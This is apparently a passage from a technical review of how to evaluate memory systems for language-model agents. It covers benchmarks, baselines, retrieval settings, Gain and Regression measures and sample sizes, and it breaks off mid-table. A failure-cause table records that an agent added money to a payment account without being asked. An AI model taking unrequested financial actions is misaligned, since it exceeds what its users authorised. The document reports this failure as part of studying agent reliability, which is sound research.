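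In a comparison of 11 memory methods on dialogue, household and coding tasks, the rankings changed with the task, so results on one benchmark were not enough to choose a method for the others. A method that stores facts in a graph had the highest LoCoMo score with all three backbone models, but on ALFWorld it ranged from three points above the agent without memory to three points below it. With Qwen3-8B, the method that came last on LoCoMo came first on ALFWorld, though by only about four tasks.

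The families also differ in the feedback they offer. A system that learns which of its memories led to success can use feedback from the three simulations, but it gets none from LoCoMo unless the evaluator reveals the answers.

| Family | Kind of memory tested | Feedback available | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Within-episode; experience, mainly procedures | Success message at the end | 140 seen, 134 unseen |
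| ScienceWorld | Within-episode; experience, mainly procedures and where things are | Points for each goal reached | 1,819 |
| WebShop | Within-episode; experience, mainly search habits | Reward after a purchase | 500 |
| LoCoMo | Facts | None | 1,986 questions on ten conversations |

Good scores on all four benchmarks amount to fewer than four independent confirmations, because three of the benchmarks are similar. ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop are all short text simulations in which an agent issues commands until it finishes or runs out of steps. A system that only prevents invalid commands, or restores earlier steps missing from the prompt, could raise all three scores without reusing any past experience. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes ScienceWorld as a test of tracking variables within a task. LoCoMo tests a different skill, so gains on both LoCoMo and ALFWorld are better evidence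 of a generally useful memory than gains on both ALFWorld and WebShop.

The three simulations aren't interchangeable, though, since raw records helped Liang and colleagues' smaller model on ALFWorld but not on ScienceWorld. Agreement among the three is therefore stronger evidence than a single result, but weaker than three independent results.

The four families also fail to test knowledge that builds up across episodes. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies tests by whether the agent needs its memory within an episode or across episodes, and whether the memory holds knowledge or ways of doing things. It treats a whole LoCoMo history as one episode, so LoCoMo counts as a test of knowledge within an episode. To test knowledge across episodes, *EvoMemBench* includes 884 tasks based on 120 sets of new information, such as an unfamiliar system of rules. The agent does several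 tasks on each set and can carry what it learned from one to the next.

The researchers sorted the material in these tasks by DeepSeek-V3.2's own score without memory, which may partly explain why memory seemed to help with hard material and hurt with easy material. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 52.1% on the easy third without memory and at most 50.0% with it. On the hard third, it scored 0% without memory and up to 13.0% with it. Because the hard third was material the model had already failed on, even a second attempt without memory might have raised the score. GPT-5-mini scored 14.4% on that third without memory. Sorting by a different model's results would avoid this problem.

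### One memory system in four studies

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turns existing benchmarks into sequences of tasks, and the agent updates its memory store after each task. Apart from Ding and colleagues' study, four studies, including *Evo-Memory*, tested A-Mem on ALFWorld. The results differ widely.

| Study | Backbone model | Where the records came from | Baseline | With A-Mem |
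|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Belief Memory* | Qwen3-Next-80B | Expert runs, stored before the test | 26.1% | 29.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The agent's own earlier tasks | 50% | 48% |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | The agent's own earlier tasks | 67.5% | 82% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | A prepared set of successes and failures | 22.4% | 26.9% |

The EvoMemBench row combines the benchmark's results for the six chores. It covers 200 tasks, a number that matches neither standard test set. Wei and colleagues also report a plainer baseline that scores 18%. Compared with that baseline, A-Mem would have gained 30 points instead of losing two.

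Some of the variation comes from the backbone models and from how each team adapted A-Mem. The rest may come from choices about the test itself. Before the first run, an evaluator should settle:

1. whose attempts fill the store
2. whether test tasks may add to it
3. whether the system builds it once or keeps revising it over a stream of tasks
4. how much the agent retrieves
5. which model writes the memories
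6. how many steps and tokens the agent may use.

### Whose attempts fill the store

Expert runs contain correct procedures in the right command format, which favours systems that copy past actions closely. They contain few of the mistakes the tested agent makes, so a system designed to learn from failures has little to learn from.

Building memory from the agent's own attempts is closer to real use, but it favours strong backbone models, which produce more successes to learn from. Giving every memory system the same prepared records makes for a fairer comparison between them, though an evaluator comparing complete agents can let each one gather its own.

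An agent's score can depend heavily on whether its memory store includes failed attempts. Wei and colleagues tested ExpRAG, a simple method that retrieves records of similar tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its success rate on ALFWorld was 59% in the main test and 25% when the store held both failures and successes. The success rate of their more elaborate system, ReMem, which can discard unhelpful records while it works, fell only from 66% to 57%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither method did worse on ALFWorld when failures were included. Storing only successes therefore favours simple retrieval, at least with some models. It also requires someone to tell the system which attempts succeeded, which users of a real assistant often won't do.

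### Whether test tasks may add to the store

If the memory store stays open to new records during the test, the score partly measures how fast the system learns. This favours systems that produce useful records after a few tasks, especially in a long test. A closed store favours systems that organise their records slowly and thoroughly, because they finish that work before the test starts.

EvoMemBench includes both versions. In the main test, the agent learns as it works through tasks of one type. In a transfer test, the researchers fill the memory store on one type, freeze it and use it on another. Transfer between types of tool-use task was fairly steady, but between ALFWorld chores it was often neutral or harmful. Memories from heating tasks, for instance, may not help much with finding a lamp.

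### A store built once: Belief Memory

*Belief Memory* is a good example of a test with a closed store. Its system, BeliefMem, can keep several competing conclusions about the same thing, each with a confidence score. After an online service repeatedly fails to respond, for example, it could store both "the service is down" and "the service is limiting requests". When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion, its confidence rises from *p* to

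$$p' = \min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

New support of strength 0.7 raises a conclusion's confidence from 0.7 to 0.91. Evidence for a competing conclusion lowers the first conclusion's confidence to 0.25.

For the ALFWorld test, the researchers gave every memory system the same expert runs to store in its own way and let each retrieve up to 20 items. No system stored any test episodes. BeliefMem's closest competitor was ReadAgent, which stores short summaries.

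| System | Expert runs stored | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 18.6% | 26.1% |
| ReadAgent | 3,000 | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| BeliefMem | 3,000 | 63.6% | 53.8% |
| BeliefMem | 1,500 | 58.6% | 61.2% |

With 3,000 runs each, BeliefMem completed 14 more tasks than ReadAgent in seen rooms and one fewer in unseen rooms. The claim that BeliefMem is better in both settings depends on the version with half the runs. The researchers suggest that too many records tie the agent to familiar rooms, but acknowledge that they didn't test this.

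Chance may explain more of BeliefMem's lead over ReadAgent in unseen rooms. BeliefMem was tested with six store sizes between 500 and 3,000 runs. With 1,500 runs, it scored about ten points higher than with 1,000 and nine points higher than with 2,000. At the other five sizes it scored between 50.8% and 54.5%, never higher than ReadAgent. Choosing the best of six sizes by test score tends to exaggerate performance, so the evaluator should choose the size on development tasks.

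On LoCoMo, BeliefMem averaged an F1 of 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini. Mem0's developers reported 41.0 for their system, but it scored 35.2 in the BeliefMem study, so BeliefMem's lead is either 1.4 points or 7.2. The study also used different backbone models for LoCoMo and the household benchmark, so it can't show whether this kind of memory helps more with dialogue or with household tasks.

### Tasks in a stream

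In a stream, a record can help only with the tasks that come after it, so task order affects the score. Wei and colleagues normally use one fixed order for all systems. In a separate test, they arranged the tasks from easy to hard and then from hard to easy. The table gives success rates for ExpRAG, ReMem and ExpRecent, which keeps condensed records of the latest tasks.

| Method | ALFWorld, easy first | ALFWorld, hard first | ScienceWorld, easy first | ScienceWorld, hard first |
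|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpRecent | 66% | 72% | 48% | 47% |
| ExpRAG | 77% | 87% | 37% | 51% |
| ReMem | 91% | 94% | 63% | 68% |

On ScienceWorld, ExpRecent beat ExpRAG by 11 points when the easy tasks came first but lost by four when the hard tasks came first. Wei and colleagues think that experience from hard tasks transfers better. With only 90 ScienceWorld tasks, the change in ranking could also be partly luck. Either way, one order isn't enough to rank two similar systems. A better test would run every system on the same several random orders.

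*Evo-Memory* measures accuracy, success rate, number of steps and how well performance holds up when the task order changes. It assesses transfer by comparing each system with a baseline over the course of the task stream. ReMem gained more on benchmarks whose tasks were more alike (the correlation was 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). None of these metrics measures forgetting directly, which requires returning to an earlier kind of task.

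An evaluator can measure transfer and forgetting by dividing the stream into *N* groups of tasks and setting aside some test tasks for each group. After each group, the agent attempts the test tasks with a frozen copy of its store. If *R*<sub>i,j</sub> is its success rate on group *j* after learning from the first *i* groups, then

$$\text{transfer}_j = R_{j-1,j} - R_{0,j}$$

$$\text{forgetting}_j = R_{j,j} - R_{N,j}$$

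Suppose an agent completes 40% of heating tasks with an empty memory store and 55% after learning only from cleaning tasks. It reaches 80% after learning from heating tasks but drops to 70% by the end of the stream. Transfer from cleaning to heating is 15 points, and forgetting is 10 points. A single average over the stream would not show either.

*Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* introduces AgentMemoryBench, which includes these separate measurements. Its five modes cover improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and conflicts between old and new knowledge. It can also mix tasks that depend on experience with conversations that depend on facts about a user. Mixing them could reveal problems that separate tests miss, such as notes about the user crowding procedures out of the search results. The researchers' own system keeps two stores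 and uses a small component to choose between them.

*Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) notes that there is no standard way to report forgetting and transfer, so the results may not be comparable with those of other studies. A stream may also contain little worth transferring. *AGENTCL* therefore compares ordinary streams with streams designed so that parts of earlier solutions are useful later.

### How much to retrieve

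Retrieving more items helps with dialogue but may hurt on household tasks. On LoCoMo, every method Huang and colleagues tested scored higher with 20 retrieved items than with one. On ALFWorld, they raised the number from one to five. The best method, which distils past attempts into strategies, lost about seven points, and the scores of two simple search methods fell below that of the agent without memory.

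They suggest that retrieved text draws the model's attention away from the current observation, which matters more when doing a household task than when answering a question about the past. Their evidence for this is limited. On ALFWorld, the share of attention on the current task fell only from 19% to 17%, and they measured it in a smaller model than the one whose success rate fell.

BeliefMem did best in unseen rooms with 20 items, which seems to contradict their result. But its items are short conclusions, whereas an item in another system may be the record of a whole episode. Allowing every system the same number of items therefore favours those with long items on LoCoMo and could disadvantage them on ALFWorld. A limit on retrieved tokens is fairer, and the evaluator can use development tasks to set a different limit for each family. EvoMemBench similarly varies the number of items, allowing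 ten for knowledge tasks and three for tasks that require action.

The setting shouldn't depend on information that a real agent wouldn't have. On LoCoMo, BeliefMem retrieves 20 items for single-hop questions and 30 for the other types. It gets the type from the benchmark's labels, but users don't label their questions.

### Which model writes the memories

Many systems use a language model to summarise, link or revise records. If each system uses a different model for this, a higher score may only reflect a better writing model. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using GPT-4o-mini for every system. This still favours methods that require little writing, since a complicated method may need a stronger model. When the writing model is stronger than the backbone model, some of the gain may also come from what the writing model adds to the records rather than from the agent's experience.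 Repeating the test with the backbone model writing its own memories would show how much of the gain depends on the stronger model.

Writing memories can also take most of the time. On LongMemEval, Huang and colleagues' version of A-Mem took about 19 hours, mostly to write its memories, while simple search methods generally took less than an hour and a half. It was also less accurate with Qwen3-32B, scoring 49% compared with 55% for a basic similarity search. A study that timed only the answers would have missed most of A-Mem's running time.

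### Step and token budgets

A tight token limit favours memory systems because they can restore information the agent no longer sees. In EvoMemBench's tool-use tasks, the software removes early parts of the episode when the prompt gets too long but keeps the retrieved memories. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the memory system ReasoningBank raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 28.5% to 43.0%. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was smaller, from 39.5% to 48.0%, and several other memory systems scored below the baseline. Testing at two limits would show how much of a gain depends on the shorter prompt.

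An equal step limit doesn't guarantee equal computation either. ReMem finished ALFWorld tasks in 11.5 steps on average, compared with 22.6 for a baseline. But ReMem can reason and reorganise its memories several times before each command, and only the command counts as a step. A fair comparison should also report the total tokens used for each task, including those used to write memories.

### Why one average misleads

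Even when every score is a percentage of completed tasks, an average can hide how systems differ on individual benchmarks. In one of the three agent frameworks used by Jiang and colleagues, the memory systems G-Memory and OAgent averaged 39.5% and 39.3% over six benchmarks. But G-Memory was seven points ahead on ALFWorld and nine points behind on ScienceWorld, so the better choice depends on the work the agent will do.

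Mixing different kinds of score is worse. Suppose that two systems have these results, where system A gives long answers to LoCoMo questions and system B gives short ones:

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, success rate | 76 | 66 |
| ScienceWorld, partial-credit score | 40 | 38 |
| WebShop, success rate | 32 | 32 |
| LoCoMo, F1 | 36 | 52 |
| LoCoMo, LLM judge | 74 | 76 |
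| **Average with F1** | **46** | **47** |
| **Average with LLM judge** | **55.5** | **53** |

System B wins with F1 and system A wins with the judge, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. The ranking can also change if the evaluator replaces ScienceWorld's partial-credit score with its success rate. The average also gives the three simulations three quarters of the weight, which is hard to justify when they test such similar skills.

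Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids mixing units but discards the size of each difference. Averaging over a group of systems can also hide the best one. In EvoMemBench, the group of systems that store procedures had the best average rank on ALFWorld, 5.60. The best single system, A-Mem, had an average rank of 1.8 but belongs to a different group that also contains several weak systems.

The safest report gives each family its own row, with the score, the baseline and the difference between them. If a single overall score is unavoidable, the evaluator should choose the measures and weights before seeing any results, then check whether other reasonable choices would change the winner.

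## Measuring whether memory helped

An agent with memory can outscore one without it because of the memory, because something else differed between the two tests, or by chance. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a no-memory baseline, a rerun of that baseline with nothing changed, and, if the history fits in the prompt, a full-context baseline.

### The three comparisons

A no-memory baseline isolates the effect of memory only if everything else stays the same. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes a test on multiple-choice questions in which memory seemed to add 37 percentage points. The researchers had corrected the program that reads the agent's chosen letter for only one version of the test. When both versions used the same program, the gain was one point.

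The memory also has to be working. In that project's earlier comparisons, nothing read the stored records, so both agents had run without memory. The researchers recommend counting how often each component runs and checking that the count isn't zero. They also suggest searching the store for the test questions before testing, because one store already held records of all 100. An agent can also leave its memory empty. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, asked a small coding agent to write notes for itself, but it did so in only 6 of 48 runs.

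The full-context baseline often beats memory systems on dialogue benchmarks, but it may be impossible to run on tasks that require action. Huang and colleagues left it out on ALFWorld because the combined records were too long for every model they tested. A smaller set of raw records may still fit. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on bugs in real software projects after it had worked on earlier tasks from the same projects. On 133 difficult tasks, the agent solved 35.3% without memory and between 35.3% and 42.6% with five memory systems. With complete records of up to 35 earlier tasks in its prompt, it solved at most 39.6%, but across all the tasks tested it took about a third fewer steps than it did without memory or with the memory systems. The memory systems had probably discarded details that would have saved the agent time. Including the complete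 records required up to about 7.5 times as much input text.

The no-memory run must be repeated because an agent rarely acts the same way twice. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) tested three memory systems in four configurations on 500 coding tasks, running each configuration four times with GPT-6 Luna as the backbone model. On average, a run with memory solved 17 to 20 tasks that a no-memory run failed, and failed 15 to 21 that the no-memory run solved. Two no-memory runs differed by 18 tasks in each direction. Without this comparison between no-memory runs, a reader might conclude that memory had helped on some tasks and harmed others.

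The agents with memory all had overall success rates within 0.4 percentage points of the no-memory agent's 73.0%, but their cost per task was 9% to 293% higher. Xu and colleagues also examined 71 runs in which an agent with memory solved a task that the no-memory agent had failed all four times. In 64 of them, an LLM judge found no sign that the agent had acted on a memory.

### Gain and Regression

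Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measure the benefits and harms of memory separately. They run the no-memory agent three times on each task and use the majority outcome as the reference. If *B*<sub>i</sub> is the reference outcome on task *i* and *M*<sub>i,t</sub> is the outcome with memory in trial *t*, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t}=1 \mid B_i=0)$$

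$$\text{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t}=0 \mid B_i=1)$$

Gain is the rate at which memory turns failures into successes, and Regression is the rate at which it turns successes into failures.

Suppose that the no-memory agent solves 126 of ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks. With memory, it solves seven of the eight it had failed but fails six that it had solved. Gain is 7/8, or 87.5%, and Regression is 6/126, or 4.8%. These rates look like a large benefit and a small harm, but the agent now solves 127 tasks, a net rise of 0.75 percentage points. If *b* is the share of tasks solved in the reference, then

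$$\text{net change} = (1-b)\times\text{Gain} - b\times\text{Regression}$$

In this example *b* is 0.94, so one point of Regression cancels nearly 16 points of Gain.

Some researchers use similar measures with different denominators. Chen, Liu and colleagues report "Rescue" and "Harm", and their figures add up only if both are shares of all tasks. Calculated that way, the example's Rescue rate is 5.2% and its Harm rate is 4.5%. Publishing the number of tasks gained and lost avoids confusion about the denominator. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues for also counting the tasks that fail either way, citing a study of nearly 6,000 runs.

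Gain and Regression both include changes that would have happened without memory. To estimate these, Lee and colleagues ran the no-memory agent three more times and compared the results with the same reference outcomes. Regression in these reruns averaged 9.7% across their tests. Only Gain or Regression above the reruns' rates is therefore evidence that memory helped or harmed the agent.

The same correction matters when researchers select tasks that an agent has failed. In *MemDev-Bench*, the no-memory agent failed each of the 133 difficult tasks in at least two of three runs, but it solved 35.3% of them in fresh runs. The best memory system solved 42.6%, an improvement of about seven points. Someone who assumed that the no-memory agent would keep failing could have credited memory with all 42.6 points.

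### The WikiTrace study

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues used Gain and Regression to evaluate WikiTrace, their own memory system. Like ExpeL, it draws short lessons from earlier attempts, but it also links each lesson to a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed and to the full record. The agent receives all the lessons at the start, with instructions to open the linked files if a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed attempt or contradicts another lesson.

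WikiTrace was compared with three other systems, ExpeL, AWM and ReasoningBank. AWM turns successful attempts into step-by-step workflows. ReasoningBank draws strategies from both successes and failures, then retrieves those from similar tasks. A fourth comparison, Insights Only, gave the agent WikiTrace's lessons without the linked files or the instructions to check them.

The study covers five benchmarks, divided into eight test suites. The benchmarks are ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft), τ³-bench Retail (serving a simulated customer) and AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps such as Venmo). In each of three trials, every system built its memory from the same no-memory attempts at 38 to 54 training tasks, depending on the benchmark. The backbone model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows averages over the trials, with scores below the no-memory baseline in bold.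 The ScienceWorld figures are partial-credit scores on ten of its 30 tasks, and all other figures are success rates.

| Suite | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank | ExpeL | Insights Only | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen rooms | 94.4 | 94.7 | **92.1** | 94.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| ALFWorld, unseen rooms | 94.3 | 97.3 | **92.8** | 98.0 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 83.7 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 91.9 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
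| PlanCraft, familiar items | 72.3 | 76.3 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| PlanCraft, new items | 56.3 | 57.3 | 61.3 | **51.0** | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| τ³-bench Retail | 86.8 | **85.5** | **86.4** | **82.5** | **85.1** | 88.2 |
| AppWorld, familiar apps | 75.4 | 79.3 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| AppWorld, new apps | 72.7 | 73.4 | **70.7** | **70.0** | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Average | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 80.3 | 87.0 | 90.2 |

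WikiTrace had the highest score on every suite. ReasoningBank raised the average by about two points but fell below the baseline on half the suites. On τ³-bench Retail, every memory method except WikiTrace scored lower than using no memory. The average also depends heavily on PlanCraft, which accounts for more than half of WikiTrace's 10.7-point gain.

Regression was 4.5% with WikiTrace, less than half the rerun's rate, and 6.5% with Insights Only. This suggests that WikiTrace made the agent less likely to fail tasks it could usually do. WikiTrace's Gain was 35 percentage points above the rerun's, compared with 27 for Insights Only and 7 to 14 for the other systems.

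These averages weight every suite equally, even those with few failures. Without memory, the agent failed most of its trials on only ten of the 235 ALFWorld tasks, and the paper's resampling figures imply that three of those ten were in seen rooms. Solving one of those three in every trial would add 33 points to the seen-room suite's Gain.

It is also unclear how much of WikiTrace's lead over Insights Only came from reading the linked files. In the three text simulations, runs in which the agent opened no files still beat Insights Only by 0.6 to 12.4 points. The agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those runs, so the instructions to check may have made it more selective. To test this, researchers could give the Insights Only agent a similar warning about unreliable lessons without giving it the files.

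The researchers repeated part of the study with a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, on PlanCraft and ScienceWorld. WikiTrace again came first, but it led Insights Only by an average of just 1.8 points. On new PlanCraft items, ExpeL scored five points below the baseline with DeepSeek but 12 above it with GLM. That gain is uncertain because ExpeL's GLM score had a standard deviation of 14 points across trials.

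### Why agents failed with memory

To find out how memory causes failures, Lee and colleagues examined 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three trials without memory. An LLM judge compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged and chose a cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The memory was wrong | 70 | A false rule about lamps in ALFWorld |
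| The memory didn't fit the task | 41 | The agent texted a reply to someone who hadn't asked for one |
| The agent misapplied a sound memory | 45 | A lesson said an order's items could change only once, and the agent inferred that its address could change repeatedly |
| The agent overlooked a better memory | 28 | It ignored advice about reading long lists and missed one of the user's friends |
| The judge found no link to memory | 171 | The agent added money to a payment account without being asked |

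The first four causes account for 52% of the failures. Many of the rest may have happened anyway, since an agent that succeeds three times can still fail on the fourth try. The judge relied on the agent's written reasoning, which may not show what caused a failure.

The lamp rule, which came from ExpeL, was that a task to look at an object under a lamp is complete once the lamp is on and the object is nearby, even if the object is on a surface. The agent actually has to be holding the object. When the task was to look at a vase, the agent switched on a lamp beside the vase and declared the task finished. Checking the successful runs behind the rule could have shown that it was wrong. In one of them, the lamp was on with a pencil next to it for several turns, but the episode ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

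The test setup may have made this mistake more damaging. The researchers had added a command that lets the agent end an episode early. Without that command, the agent might have noticed that the game was still running and picked up the vase.

Of the 355 failures, 101 occurred with ExpeL, 62 with Insights Only and 46 with WikiTrace. Wrong or unsuitable memories caused 26 of the Insights Only failures and 13 of WikiTrace's.

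Leaving out lessons from failed attempts would not necessarily help. On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, WikiTrace and Insights Only each scored higher with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and highest with both kinds. But with lessons from failures alone, Insights Only had a Regression above 9% on both benchmarks.

### When the baseline is close to 100%

The no-memory agent in the WikiTrace study completed 94.3% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks, so even a perfect memory system could add only 5.7 points, or about eight tasks. The sampling error is also large compared with that margin. For a success rate of 94% on 134 tasks, the standard error is

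$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{134}} \approx 0.021$$

or about two percentage points. The usual 95% interval, roughly two standard errors on either side, runs from 90% to 98%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate near 100%, gives 89% to 97%.

Comparing the agents task by task is more precise because it excludes tasks on which both succeed or both fail. McNemar's test uses only the remaining tasks and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if gains and losses were equally likely. In the earlier example, seven gains and six losses are the most even split possible for 13 tasks, so the probability is 1.

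When the no-memory agent fails only eight tasks, a memory system can fix seven of them, break one other task, and still fail to reach statistical significance on this test in a single run. The probability in that case is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If it fixes all eight and breaks one, the probability is 0.04, just under the threshold. An evaluator who wants to detect improvement should choose tasks that the no-memory agent fails more often.

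Repeated trials reduce the effect of chance, but repeating the same 134 tasks in the same four rooms doesn't show how the agent would do elsewhere. Each trial should also rebuild the memory, since the result can depend on which lessons the system happens to draw. On new PlanCraft items, the standard deviation across trials was 1.2 points without memory, 8.5 with WikiTrace and 10.7 with Insights Only. An interval calculated from a single run leaves out this variation, and *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* reports that such intervals understated the uncertainty by a factor of two.

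A high baseline can also mean the agent is looking up the answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues' no-memory agent solved 93.3% of its coding tasks with unrestricted web access, often by finding the original fix online. When they blocked those sources, it solved 73.2%.

### How many tasks are enough

Renor shows that results from a few dozen tasks can be misleading. The study used Gemma 4 31B, a small model, in software that cuts the early part of an episode when the prompt gets too long. In one version, the software then reminded the agent of its latest finding.

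| Tasks | Solved with reminder | Solved without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 | 29 | 25 | +8.3 points |
| Next 50 | 18 | 23 | −10.0 points |
| All 98 | 47 | 48 | −1.0 point |

Two runs without the reminder had disagreed on nine of the first 48 tasks (19%), yet a report on those tasks alone could have presented the reminder as a promising improvement. Renor also develops a memory product, which the study didn't test, so this null result doesn't favour the author's commercial interests.

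The share of tasks that change outcome helps determine how many tasks an evaluator needs. If *d* is that share and *δ* is the true difference in success rate, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,d}{\delta^2}$$

This assumes one run of each agent on each task. At Renor's rate of 19%, detecting a ten-point difference takes about 150 tasks and a five-point difference about 590. In the study by Xu and colleagues, only about 7% of tasks changed outcome between no-memory runs, so detecting a five-point difference would take about 230 tasks. Two no-memory runs on a sample of tasks are enough to estimate *d* roughly before the main test.

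### Success in every trial

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. Suppose that an agent averages 94% over three trials. If it always fails the same tasks, it succeeds every time on 94% of them. If every task has a 94% chance of success in each trial, it succeeds all three times on only 83%. Over ten trials, that falls to 54%. In general, if *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance of success on task *i* and there are *N* tasks, then

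$$\text{average success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$$

$$\text{success in all } k \text{ trials} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^{\,k}$$

The second measure is closer to what people mean by reliability, because someone who uses an agent to process refunds every day needs it to work every time.

The WikiTrace paper doesn't report the share of tasks the agent completed in all three trials, but its other figures give a range for ALFWorld. Without memory, the agent failed 40 of 705 runs (three on each of 235 tasks), and it failed ten tasks more than once. It therefore succeeded in all three trials on between 205 and 215 tasks, or 87% to 91%. With WikiTrace it failed nine runs, so it succeeded every time on at least 226 tasks, or 96%. The average success rate rose by 4.4 percentage points, while the share of tasks completed in every trial rose by between 5 and 11 points.

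Three trials per task are a minimum. An agent that completes a task only 80% of the time still has a 51% chance of completing it in all three. Evaluators who want to make claims about reliability need more trials, even if they can run them only on a sample of the tasks.

### Stronger and weaker models

Memory that helps one model may harm another. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) gave five models stored experience for fixing bugs in software projects. For each task, the system chose one of 300 earlier runs and gave the agent a summary of about 270 tokens, which covered finding, understanding and fixing the fault, then checking the fix. In the full version, when the agent first failed a test, it also saw the earlier run's edits for one step. The table shows how many of the 99 tasks each model solved in one run.

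| Model | No memory | Summary only | Full REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 27 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 31 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 47 |

The summary helped the three weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones. Even when the researchers supplied a summary of the run that the benchmark labels as related, Opus 4.8 solved 42 tasks and Sonnet 5 solved 50, both fewer than without memory, so choosing the wrong earlier run doesn't explain the losses. The researchers suggest, but didn't directly test, that a strong model would find the fault anyway and that another run's solution disrupts the model's own reasoning.

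Some evidence suggests that memory harms stronger models, but it comes from one run of each condition on two models. If between 7% and 19% of tasks change outcome by chance, as in the studies by Xu and colleagues and Renor, the difference between two identical runs would have a standard deviation of about three to four tasks. Opus 4.8's loss of eight tasks is therefore probably real, but Sonnet 5's loss of two with the summary could easily be chance.

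The benefit for weaker models isn't certain either. Only Sonnet 4.5 had three runs of each condition, and its average success rate rose from 24.9% to 27.6% with full REM. Across 297 pairs of attempts, 20 succeeded only with memory and 12 only without it. McNemar's test gives a 22% chance of a split at least this uneven if memory had no effect. Full REM also cut the cost per task by 17%, which the researchers consider more robust than the rise in success.

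Memory doesn't always hurt an agent that does well without it. WikiTrace improved an ALFWorld agent that already completed 94% of its tasks. Of the systems tested, only ReasoningBank made that agent worse, and only slightly. *MemDev-Bench* includes 50 tasks that its no-memory agent usually solved, and in fresh runs that agent succeeded 94.0% of the time. The five memory systems averaged 94.9% on these tasks when the stored history contained only related tasks and 93.5% when it also included unrelated ones. Both averages differ from the no-memory rate by less than one task in 50, so they are weak evidence that memory either helped or hurt.

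Results from small or older models may therefore not carry over to current ones. Huang and colleagues tested three small models on ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks. Without memory, the models completed 5.7%, 7.5% and 22.4% of them, and the best memory method raised the strongest model to 32.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 94.3% of the same tasks without memory. A record of how to heat a mug may help a model that would otherwise fail the task, but a model that succeeds without the record gains nothing from it and may take longer because it has to read it.

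The small-model results are still useful to someone who plans to run a small model. For any other model, the evaluator has to repeat the comparison. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues recommend running a short no-memory pilot with each model before adding memory. The pilot also shows whether the model fails enough of the benchmark's tasks for memory to help.

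## Testing whether the agent uses what it remembers

An agent with a store of lessons may complete more tasks because the lessons contain useful information, because the prompt is longer, or because a heading labels them as advice from past attempts and so leads the agent to work more carefully. The agent may also seem to follow a lesson while doing what it would have done anyway, since any current language model can work out how to clean a mug without one. To test whether the content matters, researchers keep the memory in the prompt and change its text.

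*VibeMemBench* (2026) ran a simple test of this kind on coding agents, replacing the records of earlier work with a short passage about a woman who likes to cook dumplings and a cat asleep on a sofa. Three models each attempted 111 tasks four times. Their success rates were 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points lower than without memory, and all three differences could be due to chance. The real records had raised success rates, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. But the passage and the records differed in length, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of prompt length.

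An irrelevant memory may still affect some models. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a study of which news outlets six models cite. A memory about houseplants made no detectable difference on average, but one model, Fable, became 20 points more likely to include right-leaning outlets. With six models and five measures, one or two such results could easily be chance. Even so, testing an irrelevant memory on the model being evaluated is safer than relying on an average over other models.

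### The faithfulness study

Zhao and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests, covering four memory systems, 13 backbone models and nine environments.

| System | What it gives the agent | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Raw records and condensed lessons, fixed before the test | ALFWorld, WebShop, questions about Wikipedia |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Similar past problems with their answers, plus reusable strategies and code | Two mathematics and two science benchmarks |
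| ReasoningBank | Condensed lessons only | WebArena, a set of simulated websites |
| G-Memory | Two kinds of raw record and condensed lessons, for a team of agents | ALFWorld, checking factual claims |

Only ExpeL's store stays fixed. The other three systems keep adding to theirs during the test.

The researchers altered the text that the agent received in five ways. The examples come from a question-answering task.

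| Intervention | Applied to | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Both forms | The heading with nothing under it | "Here are some examples:" and then a blank |
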